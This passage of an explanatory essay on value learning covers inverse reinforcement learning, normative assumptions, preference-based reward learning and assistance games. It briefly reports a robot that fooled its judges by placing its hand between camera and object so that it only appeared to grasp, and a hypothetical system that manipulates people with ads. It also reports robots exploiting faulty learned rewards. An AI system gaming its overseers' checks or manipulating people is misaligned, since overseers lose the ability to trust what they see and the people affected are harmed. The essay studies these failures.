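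In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider measures of complexity that also count how long a program takes to run. These don't remove the problem, because the creature of habit's program takes about as long to run as the policy itself. In a note introducing *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He regards it as suggestive, not conclusive, about the other ways machine learning favours simple models.

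### What Mindermann and Armstrong argue but don't prove

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as "0" and every other pair requires an extremely long program. Switching between two languages changes all the lengths by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit to how large that amount can be. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negating a reward function take only short programs. Researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable, although ordinary programming languages would meet this definition.

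A degenerate pair can be among the simplest and still be far less probable than the true pair. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If the true pair took 999,980 bits and the creature of habit took 1,000,030, the true pair would be 2⁵⁰, or more than a quadrillion, times as probable. Mindermann and Armstrong can therefore conclude that a learner would choose a degenerate pair only if the reasonable pair is considerably more complex. They argue for this at length but state it as a conjecture.

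Mindermann and Armstrong argue that human biases are very complicated. In anchoring experiments, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered more for goods if those digits formed a high number. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include details like this. They also point out that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so choosing a particular pair requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

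These arguments are weaker than the proof. If people's biases are complicated, so is their behaviour, and the shortest program that produces that behaviour may have to describe the biases anyway. An explanation can also contain information that the data lack and still be shorter than the data. For example, the laws of physics are much shorter than a record of actual events, but they imply what would have happened if the Moon had been heavier, which the record does not.

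The conjecture still seems plausible. There is no particular reason why evolution would have produced a brain that divides neatly into goals and planning, so the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not divide that way either. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) even uses Occam's razor to argue for something like the creature of habit. It claims that socially learned scripts can explain everything that reward maximisation explains, with fewer assumptions. On this theory, people's preferences are products of memory, identity and social context, not the underlying cause of what they do.

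If the conjecture is false, and the true pair is the simplest, the reversed pair is still nearly as simple.

### Normative assumptions

A learner can rule out the perfectly irrational cake-hater by assuming that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want. This is a normative assumption, one about what people want or how rational they are that can't be learned by observing their behaviour. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

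*Normative assumptions*, one of Armstrong's later posts, uses the anchoring experiment to show how these judgements work. In its example, one shopper offers less for a product after hearing a low random number, another after the seller insults them in private, and a third after an insult that will be broadcast to the world. The change in behaviour is the same each time, but *Normative assumptions* treats the effect of the random number as a bias, the response to the public insult as perfectly rational and the response to the private insult as somewhere in between. People's ideas about rationality are largely ideas about what should and shouldn't matter to a decision, and the shoppers' offers don't show that insults should matter and random numbers shouldn't.

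The theorem doesn't establish how many assumptions a learner needs. In a discussion below Armstrong's informal version, one reader objected that natural assumptions are easy to find. For example, someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, rather than to stab themselves, gives good evidence against many absurd reward functions. Armstrong replied that a few obvious tests leave far too many candidates, and that adding enough tests to find the right one amounts to writing the reward function by hand. The reader has a good case that the theorem alone isn't a strong argument against inverse reinforcement learning, but a learner whose assumptions rule out absurd values can still be confidently wrong about ordinary ones.

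### Wrong models of people

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people are rational apart from random errors. Under this assumption, a learner won't conclude that someone who eats cake hates it or eats it only out of habit. But it will draw the wrong conclusion about someone who plans to skip the cake and then gives in that evening. If it sees only what they eat, it will infer that they value cake more than feeling well, when the reverse is true.

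Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in 2017 that a wrong model of a person can lead a system to infer the wrong values even when the model predicts behaviour well. In one of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A rational person who cared about the task would have done it straight away, so by the sixth day a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random errors is very confident that she doesn't care about it. When Alice finally finishes, the learner's estimate of how much she cares only returns to about where it began. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

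A model can predict someone's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about their values. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be less accurate if it's slightly wrong about how the person plans, so a learner that optimises only for accuracy might choose the model with the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts what he would do in many circumstances, but it doesn't follow that an assistant should offer him cigarettes.

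Limited attention causes a similar problem. Someone watching the traffic cones may cross a patch of ice without noticing it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) examines how standard IRL handles such behaviour by letting it add a bonus for crossing ice to the person's reward function. IRL needs the bonus to explain the crossing because it assumes that the person saw everything. People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even research that allows for people's mistakes has usually assumed that their policy stays fixed. Under that assumption, someone who tries a different cake every night until they find a favourite would look inconsistent.

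*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. This is a more practical worry than Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem because it also affects learners with sensible assumptions.

Overestimating a person's rationality is especially risky if the system can influence them. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. If every choice reveals what a person wants, manipulation can't be harmful, because whatever it makes someone choose is evidence of what they wanted.

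However, people's mistakes can also help a learner that understands them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a hole, with a larger reward in one direction and a smaller one in the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour gives no information about which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows the person is an optimist can work out which reward they prefer. The difficulty therefore arises when the learner doesn't know which mistakes people make.

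### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

A learner might be able to find out what mistakes people make by watching them act when it already knows what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people. Each moved around a grid of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which added or subtracted points. Some were overconfident or underconfident about not slipping off course, some planned only a few steps ahead, some discounted the future hyperbolically, and one was fully rational. The researchers also made a noisy version of each type, giving 12 in all.

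Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it took in a map and a reward function and returned a policy. One method first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another method had no known rewards. Instead, it began with a network trained to imitate a rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The researchers measured how many points an agent could earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum:

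| What the method assumed or learned | Average share of possible points |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| People are rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from rationality | 86.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The bottom row is a practical example of the theorem. When the method didn't start by assuming rationality, it learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted. But it was the best of these methods at predicting what they would do, so a developer who checked only predictions would have chosen the wrong one. When the walls changed and the rewards stayed the same, this method predicted 72.4% of the fully rational demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started by assuming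 rationality.

The results are less encouraging about learning biases than the averages suggest. Shah and colleagues also tried replacing the neural network, which plans imperfectly, with an exact planner that assumed rational behaviour. For all five biases without added noise, the exact planner did better than the one learned from known rewards, even though its assumption was wrong. But it did badly with some noisy demonstrators. For one that was rational apart from random errors, it reached only 8.7%, compared with 91.4% for the learned planner.

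Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid this trade-off by not modelling the planner. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which they know both. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator, so the imperfect planner probably caused much of the earlier loss.

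They also tested simulated robot arms. In some demonstrations the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, which in the most extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. The system still learned nearly optimal behaviour when each wrong place corresponded to only one goal. A demonstrator who always does the opposite of what they want, like the cake-hater, is therefore as informative as a rational one once the learner has seen enough examples with known rewards. In another test the arm had to move an object, but the demonstrator only gestured towards the goal. On a scale where 1 means the object reached the goal and 0 means it got no closer, the system scored 0.82. An agent trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and standard imitation methods scored zero or less.

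The method's normative assumption is that the rewards are known. In a simulation, researchers know them because they programmed them. With real people, someone has to decide what the people in the training examples wanted. That seems safe for a chess champion playing for a large prize, who surely wants to win, but the same champion may be trying to lose when playing a small child. The method also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a person's mistakes at chess may reveal little about why they eat cake.

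### Assumptions from brains and from text

Knowing what a person is thinking might help us infer their values when their behaviour doesn't. Mindermann and Armstrong give a poker example in which two opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds four tens. That is unlikely given the cards, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning that she matches Bob's bet and the better hand wins the money. If Alice wants the money, calling makes sense because the cards suggest that she will win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, calling makes sense because his confidence suggests that he has the tens.

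Someone who could read Alice's decision process might see whether she estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But they would first have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that requires interpretation too.

Assumptions are easier to get from text. In novels, advice columns and arguments about who was to blame, people often explain what others wanted and where they went wrong. A language model trained on this writing can often interpret the chess champion's weak move sensibly, taking into account whether the opponent is a rival or a child. People have already applied the relevant assumptions in what they wrote, so the model doesn't have to derive them from behaviour.

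The assumptions in text may be wrong, however. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' predictions with a large dataset of human decisions and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. According to the paper, these predictions are closer to how people expect others to behave than to how people actually behave. A model with this bias might conclude, much as a casual observer would, that the cake-eater just likes cake. The models in the study included GPT-4o, which is now old, so later models may have less of this bias. But matching people's ordinary judgements more closely wouldn't necessarily remove it, because people share it.

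### Speech is behaviour too

Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem. Speaking is an action, so what people say is part of their policy, and Mindermann and Armstrong's proof still applies when the possible actions include sentences. Suppose someone who eats cake every night says, "I wish I ate less of it." This seems to rule out the contented cake-lover, but the creature of habit may say it out of habit, and the perfectly irrational cake-hater may choose the sentence that serves their goals worst, just as they choose the worst dessert.

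A statement helps only if the learner assumes that what people say has something to do with what they want. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to be happy eating cake or to be trying and failing to cut down. If it assumes that a person trying to cut down would say "I wish I ate less of it" with probability 0.6 and a happy cake-eater with probability 0.1, then hearing the sentence makes the odds 6 to 1 that the owner is trying to cut down. If it assumes that everyone says such things out of politeness, the odds remain even. The robot can't learn which assumption is right by watching its owner unless it already assumes something else about what the owner wants.

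People lie, and they are often wrong about themselves. *Normative assumptions* points out that training a system to discount lies and half-truths would require labelled examples, and that those labels would also come from people. If the system can't trust someone who says "I am not racist", it can't simply trust that person's claim to be telling the truth.

Still, the assumption that people often mean what they say is easier to defend than an assumption about how rational all their actions are, because it covers much less. To infer values from actions, a learner needs models of how people go wrong when they eat, save, drive and procrastinate, and these models may have little in common. A single assumption about sincerity can apply to statements about all of these activities. It also doesn't require people to act on their values, since someone can sincerely wish to eat less cake and still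 eat it every night.

People can also check part of the assumption. If someone says there is milk in the fridge, a listener can look. Over time, listeners learn who is reliable, on which subjects, and when people have a reason to lie. They can't check in the same way whether a person really wants to eat less cake, so a learner has to assume that people who are honest about checkable facts are fairly honest about their wishes. This is a large extrapolation, but actions offer no similar track record, because there is usually no independent way to check whether an action served the person's values.

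A whole community also can't systematically say the opposite of what it means for very long, because words get their meaning from how people use them. If everyone who wanted cake said "I don't want cake", children would learn that this sentence is how to ask for cake, and it would come to mean that. Nothing comparable prevents a whole community from eating badly or saving too little. This gives an ordinary learner a reason to take statements roughly at face value, though it doesn't answer a determined sceptic about meaning, whose doubts apply to words and actions alike.

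Finally, people can talk about their own mistakes. When the cake-eater says "I only eat it because it's there", they give information about their planner as well as their reward function. They can also give this information through actions, such as throwing the rest of the cake away or leaving cake out of next week's shopping order. A learner could treat choices made in advance as better evidence of what someone wants than choices made in front of an open fridge. This too is a normative assumption, though a reasonable one.

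The theorem therefore gives LaCroix's claim only limited support. It shows that a learner needs assumptions that behaviour can't provide, but designers can build these in without anyone talking to the system. A robot that understands no language could learn that its owner wants to eat less cake if it treats choices made in advance as more reliable than impulsive ones. Talking to the owner would still help with mistakes that the designers hadn't considered.

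## Teaching a backflip by choosing between video clips

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. It's hard to demonstrate a backflip for a robot that is just a single jointed leg, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used choices like these to teach a simulated robot of this kind, Hopper, to do backflips. They gave the system no demonstration and no formula for a good backflip. It learned from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

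### Clips, choices and practice

Hopper started by moving at random. The system cut one- to two-second clips of its movements and showed them in pairs to a person, who could pick one, call it a tie or answer "can't tell". A small neural network, the reward model, learned to score each moment so that the clips the person preferred had higher totals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted Hopper's policy to get a higher score. As Hopper's behaviour changed, the system cut new clips, and the person's choices between them corrected the reward model.

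To decide which clips to show, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the person's answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed the person the pairs the models disagreed on most. This was a rough way to find informative questions, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Continuing to ask for comparisons throughout training was more important. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies.

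The method also taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an agent in a driving game to keep level with other cars with about 1,300. On eight standard robot tasks that had a scoring rule, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the rule itself. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

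DeepMind (2017) announced that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough to train the system, and gave the backflip as an example. But according to the paper, the researchers gave the feedback for the backflip. Contractors who didn't know the system judged most of the standard robot tasks.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To learn from a choice, the system needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the probability that the person picks A is

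P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is Jeon and colleagues' formula for two options, with β = 1. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total reward of 3 and clip B a total reward of 1. The probability that the person picks A is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 101 would give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

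Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the person's answers. The model changes little if the person picks clip A, as it predicted, and much more if they pick B, to which it gave a probability of only 0.12. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

Under the plain formula, mistakes are almost impossible when one clip is much better. If the clips' scores differ by 10, the chance of picking the worse one is about 1 in 22,000, so one accidental choice could distort the scores badly. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises that chance to about 1 in 20.

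### Where the rest of the information came from

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, so 900 choices provide at most 900 bits, the figure given in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). (Using the tie button could raise the limit somewhat, and mistakes lower it. If 5% of the choices were wrong, they would provide no more than about 640 bits.)

The reward model, a network with two layers of 64 units, had many more unknowns than that. If its inputs were Hopper's 11 sensor readings and 3 motor commands, it had about 5,200 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could take only two values, specifying them all would take about 5,200 bits.

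The comparisons didn't have to determine every parameter, because many settings produce nearly the same scores. The network's design and a penalty on large parameters also acted as a prior, making some scoring rules much easier to learn than others.

The inputs also made the task easier. OpenAI spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. This reward multiplies the robot's backward roll by a factor that depends on its height and two other quantities, all calculated from the sensor readings and motor commands. The goal is therefore quite simple for a learner that already has these measurements. The handwritten reward also produced backflips, though OpenAI judged them much less elegant than the ones learned from comparisons between clips.

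The comparisons also conveyed only what counted as a backflip, not how to do one. Hopper learned the movements through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The reward model scored all of that practice, but the person saw only a small part of it.

In the standard version of these tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which can teach a learner that falling is bad before anyone has given feedback. The researchers removed this hidden source of information by replacing the rule with a penalty that the system had to learn from the comparisons.

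Only the humans in the experiment used language. Christiano and colleagues describe starting from a goal expressed in natural language and asking a person to judge how well the behaviour fulfils it. The contractors on the standard tasks also had written instructions, which for Hopper were to prefer movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. But the robot received only the choices, and its networks had never been trained on text. The backflip therefore shows that a learner without language can learn a new goal from a few hundred wordless answers. This is consistent with LaCroix's claim about robust alignment, because LaCroix thinks simple signals can convey simple goals, and a backflip is that kind of goal.

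### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI reports that in another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to judge depth.

The judges' choices may have been good evidence about which clip looked more like grasping, but more choices from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same trick. Telling the robot in words to hold the object properly wouldn't have been enough either if the judges had kept rewarding whatever looked right. They needed a better view of what the robot was doing, much as the owner in the cleaner example needed to look at the kitchen. The same problem arises when a company trains a chatbot on ratings from users who can't check its answers.

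### What a comparison adds to a demonstration

Comparisons can supply information that a demonstration leaves out. In the desk example, after a person guided the robot arm along path P, the possible weights for closeness to the table (w1) and distance from the laptop (w2) still covered a range of 143 degrees. If the robot then asks the person to choose between path S, which scores 3 for closeness and 0 for distance, and path T, which scores 0 and 3, a preference for S means that w1 is at least as large as w2, which narrows the range to about 72 degrees.

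The robot could have learned this without anyone moving the furniture. The demonstration showed that P was better than Q, which scores 2 and 1, and R, which scores 1 and 2, but not which of Q and R was better. If the person prefers Q to R, then 2w1 + w2 ≥ w1 + 2w2, which also simplifies to w1 ≥ w2. The robot can therefore learn what to do after the furniture moves by asking the person to compare two paths they would never take.

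*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves a general version of this result. With unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible reward functions than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. The proof treats each of the other signals as a restricted comparison. Among paths from the same starting point, a demonstration ranks the best path above the others, and a correction ranks one path above another. An emergency stop ranks stopping above carrying on. A person who can compare any two paths can provide all these rankings and others.

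The result relies on strong assumptions. The reward has to be a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, people must never choose the worse path, and they must be able to compare any two paths, even ones with different starting points. At least one of the extra rankings has to add new information. Since the proof allows comparisons between every pair of paths, their advantage is not very surprising.

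With a limited number of questions, though, demonstrations are more informative than comparisons. In a small grid world with two features, a single demonstration narrowed the possible feature weights to a small range. Randomly chosen comparisons came close to that only after about 15 to 20 questions. In a world with lava, random comparisons did worse than even emergency stops, because the two paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava. This fits Jeon and colleagues' finding that demonstrations are most useful early on and comparisons later.

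### What a ranking leaves out

Even a complete and accurate ranking can leave out how much better one result is than another. Suppose a robot can deliver a full mug of coffee, deliver a half-full one or drop the mug. One owner values these results at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 10, 1 and 0. Both rank them in the same order. The robot can walk slowly and be sure of delivering a half-full mug, or hurry and be equally likely to deliver a full one or drop it. Hurrying is worth 5 on average to both owners. Walking slowly is worth 9 to the first and 1 to the second, so the robot should walk slowly for the first and hurry for the second.

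Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited error-free comparisons don't contain enough information to guarantee the best policy when actions have uncertain results. The robot could get the missing information by asking people to compare gambles, such as a half-full mug for certain against a 50% chance of a full one.

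People's mistakes can also supply this information, as they can with demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons of clips of any length identify the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. In the desk example, suppose the person picks P over Q 88% of the time and Q over R 62% of the time. The formula then gives w1 + 2w2 = 2 and w1 − w2 = 0.5, so the weights are 1 and 0.5, which narrows the 72-degree range to a single direction. But this works only if people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, exactly as the formula predicts. If the person picked Q over P because they were checking their phone, the robot would calculate the wrong weights.

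Comparisons also can't reveal the reward for events that never happen in the clips. If mugs can't break in a simulator, one reward function might heavily penalise broken mugs and another might not penalise them at all, yet both could rank every possible clip identically. They would lead to different behaviour in a real kitchen. Skalse and colleagues note that when the situations that can arise in a new environment are very different, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

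Some choices are difficult because people care about things that conflict. A passenger might prefer one drive for its speed and another for its safety without thinking either is better overall. Christiano and colleagues' system discarded "can't tell" answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) instead treat them as evidence of a conflict in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, which adds "incomparable" to the possible answers and extends the Bradley-Terry model to several objectives.

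A system can learn from a person's answers that their objectives conflict, but not always what those objectives are. In one model, unlimited answers identify the total value of each option. With two objectives, the system still can't tell which is which, or the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of separate objectives can fit the same answers. Two passengers with different reasons for hesitating could therefore give identical answers. A passenger could resolve some of this ambiguity by saying "that one was faster, but it frightened me."

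### Good predictions and bad behaviour

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately by learning a feature that merely accompanies what they want. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested it with three simulated robot arms, one that had to reach a target, one that had to feed a patient with a spoon and one that had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm.

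The researchers generated the comparisons from a known reward function, so they could check what the system had missed. They used 52,326 comparisons for each task and gave the reward model all the measurements it needed. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
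|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot shows how this can happen. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further in one direction was better, when it should have learned that bringing it closer to the mouth was better. The two are equivalent as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

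The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Good examples in the training data had involved slightly higher speeds, so the reward model had learned a small bonus for speed. Spinning was far faster than anything in those examples, so the bonus became large. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad behaviour a higher score than the behaviour of the robot trained on the true reward, which shows that the robots had optimised the learned reward successfully and that the reward itself was wrong.

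Testing on more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because hardly any would include a spoon behind a head. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. The scratching robot's reward model had all the low-level data about contact and force but couldn't combine that data into a measure of a successful scratch. The robot did much better when the researchers added a single measurement for whether it had scratched.

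Tien and colleagues collected their comparisons before training the robots, so their results are weaker evidence against a system that keeps asking for feedback. In the backflip experiment, a person who saw Hopper spinning uselessly could have chosen another clip. But this safeguard works only if the bad behaviour appears during training and the person notices it.

### Adding a reason to each choice

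A person who chooses between two clips often knows why, but a click doesn't record the reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds the reason in a short sentence. In the paper's main example, a person wants a robot to pick up a large box. Every training comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a preference for red would explain the choices just as well as a preference for large boxes. The sentence "because it is larger" identifies size as the reason.

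The ReCouPLe method uses a language model to turn the sentence giving the person's reason into a list of numbers, which marks a direction in a mathematical space. A second network places each clip in the same space. The method then splits each clip's reward into a part that lies along the reason's direction and a remainder. During training, the first part must predict the person's choice by itself. The stricter of the method's two versions also penalises any difference between the two clips' remainders.

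For example, suppose the clip with the large red cube starts with 1 point from the part that matches the reason, "larger", and 4 from the remainder, while the clip with the small blue cube starts with 1 from each. The totals of 5 and 2 correctly predict that the person will choose the first clip, but the whole difference comes from the remainder, which may reflect colour. Training pushes the numbers towards something like 4 and 1 for the first clip and 1 and 1 for the second. The totals stay the same, but the difference now comes from the part that matches "larger".

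The researchers tested this with simulated robots that had to pick up, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. They then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model preferred the clip with the larger cube. A random guess would be right half the time. When they trained on picking and placing, with 1,000 comparisons for each task, the results were:

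| Method | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task, no reasons | 54% | 83% |
| One model for both tasks, no reasons | 60% | 82% |
| One model, reason used as an extra score | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82% | 94% |

Adding reasons to the data barely helped on its own. The third method had the same sentences as ReCouPLe, but its reward model could keep relying on colour. Masked IRL gave a similar result for demonstrations, where an instruction helped more when the system used it to work out which measurements mattered.

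Hwang and colleagues found that ReCouPLe needed far fewer comparisons when people gave reasons for their choices. On the picking task, it was right 73% of the time with 200 comparisons, while the shared model without reasons reached 69% with 2,000. On the placing task, with the same numbers of comparisons, ReCouPLe reached 75% and the shared model 77%. People wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons, ReCouPLe still got 78% on picking and 94% on placing.

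When the researchers trained on all four tasks, however, ReCouPLe did slightly worse on pulling than the shared model without reasons (86% against 91%). In another test, they trained models on three tasks that involved moving a puck, using a variety of reasons, and tested them on a fourth. The stricter version correctly predicted 66% of preferences on the new task, which is better than the shared model without reasons (55%) but still far from reliable.

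Colour misled the models even more when they worked from images. A model trained only on picking, without reasons, chose the larger cube 17% of the time after the swap, so it was mostly following colour. Trained on all four tasks, ReCouPLe reached 96%, compared with 53% for the shared model without reasons. Part of ReCouPLe's improvement came from the variety of tasks, since it reached only 71% when trained on two.

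All these preferences and reasons came from computer programs, and the robots were simulated. In the cube tests, the program always gave the true reason. In the puck tests, it picked reasons at random, favouring those that contributed most to the choice. People may give a reason that sounds good but isn't the real one, or may not know why they preferred a clip. The experiments don't test how well the method would handle either case.

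A single comparison between a large blue cube and a small red one would also separate size from colour without language, but someone would have to realise that colour might be a problem and create that pair of clips. A person who says "because it is larger" doesn't need to know that the cubes' colours have misled the robot. The same reason also counts against explanations based on the lighting, the background or the cube's position. If eight features always accompany the preferred clip, more comparisons like these provide no information about which one matters, while a truthful reason that names it provides three bits.

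## A Minecraft assistant that works out what a person is building

A house is a more complex goal than a backflip, because the person building it has hundreds of details in mind. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it what each house should look like. The assistant watches a person place and break blocks, works out what they are probably building and adds blocks of its own. It receives no words, and its neural network was not trained on text.

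The houses stand in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each factor of ten is worth about 3.32 bits, so picking out one of these goals takes about 1,330 bits. A person who could only compare pairs of houses would have to make at least 1,330 choices. Building the house would be quicker, since a simulated person working alone took about 245 actions.

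### One reward, known to one player

Laidlaw and colleagues treat the task as an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game of this kind for two players, a person and a robot, who act in the same world. At each step both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ is what the person wants, such as the plan of a house. Only the person knows θ, but both players know the prior probability of each possible value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, plus θ itself in the person's case.

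The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it learns from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it should help them get coffee, not want any itself.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. But someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible isn't teaching a robot that is watching very well. A teacher might also show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try making a cup. In an assistance game, the person has a reason to teach, because they benefit from what the robot learns.

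In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. If they ignore the robot, they will make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot then learns only that θ is below 0.5. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the average of the values still possible is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. The 92 staples are worth about 46.9 to the person.

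If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51 points. The person gives up 0.02 points at the start and ends up about 4 points better off. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

The researchers also simulated people guiding a robot around a map, using 500 random sets of preferences. The robot did better afterwards when the simulated person had chosen a path to inform it than when they had collected as much reward as possible. In one example, the person collecting reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the person teaching the robot visited both good areas.

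### Acting to inform, and reading it correctly

Real people also choose more informative actions when they are teaching. In the coloured-tile experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, people who were just playing took efficient routes, while those who were teaching went out of their way to cross several safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them. In another experiment, people had to reach one of three goals. Teachers more often took a route that ruled out the other goals early, on 1.82 of every three relevant attempts compared with 1.05 for people who weren't teaching. Teachers did this even though reaching the goal would have shown which one it was.

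A robot that takes such actions at face value can miss the message. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who each have one block to add to a stack of two. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side. The other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, to which the robot gives a probability of b, and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the L would have done the same half the time, since the blocks can go on in either order. A robot that assumes the person is simply building therefore raises its probability to

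2b / (1 + b)

If b started at 0.2, it has risen only to 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the L. The person couldn't have prevented this, because putting their own block on top would also have led to an L. The same thing happens whenever b starts below 1/3. A robot that expects signals would reason that someone who wanted the L would have put their block on top, where it fits only the L, so it would take the block at the side as a sign of the first shape.

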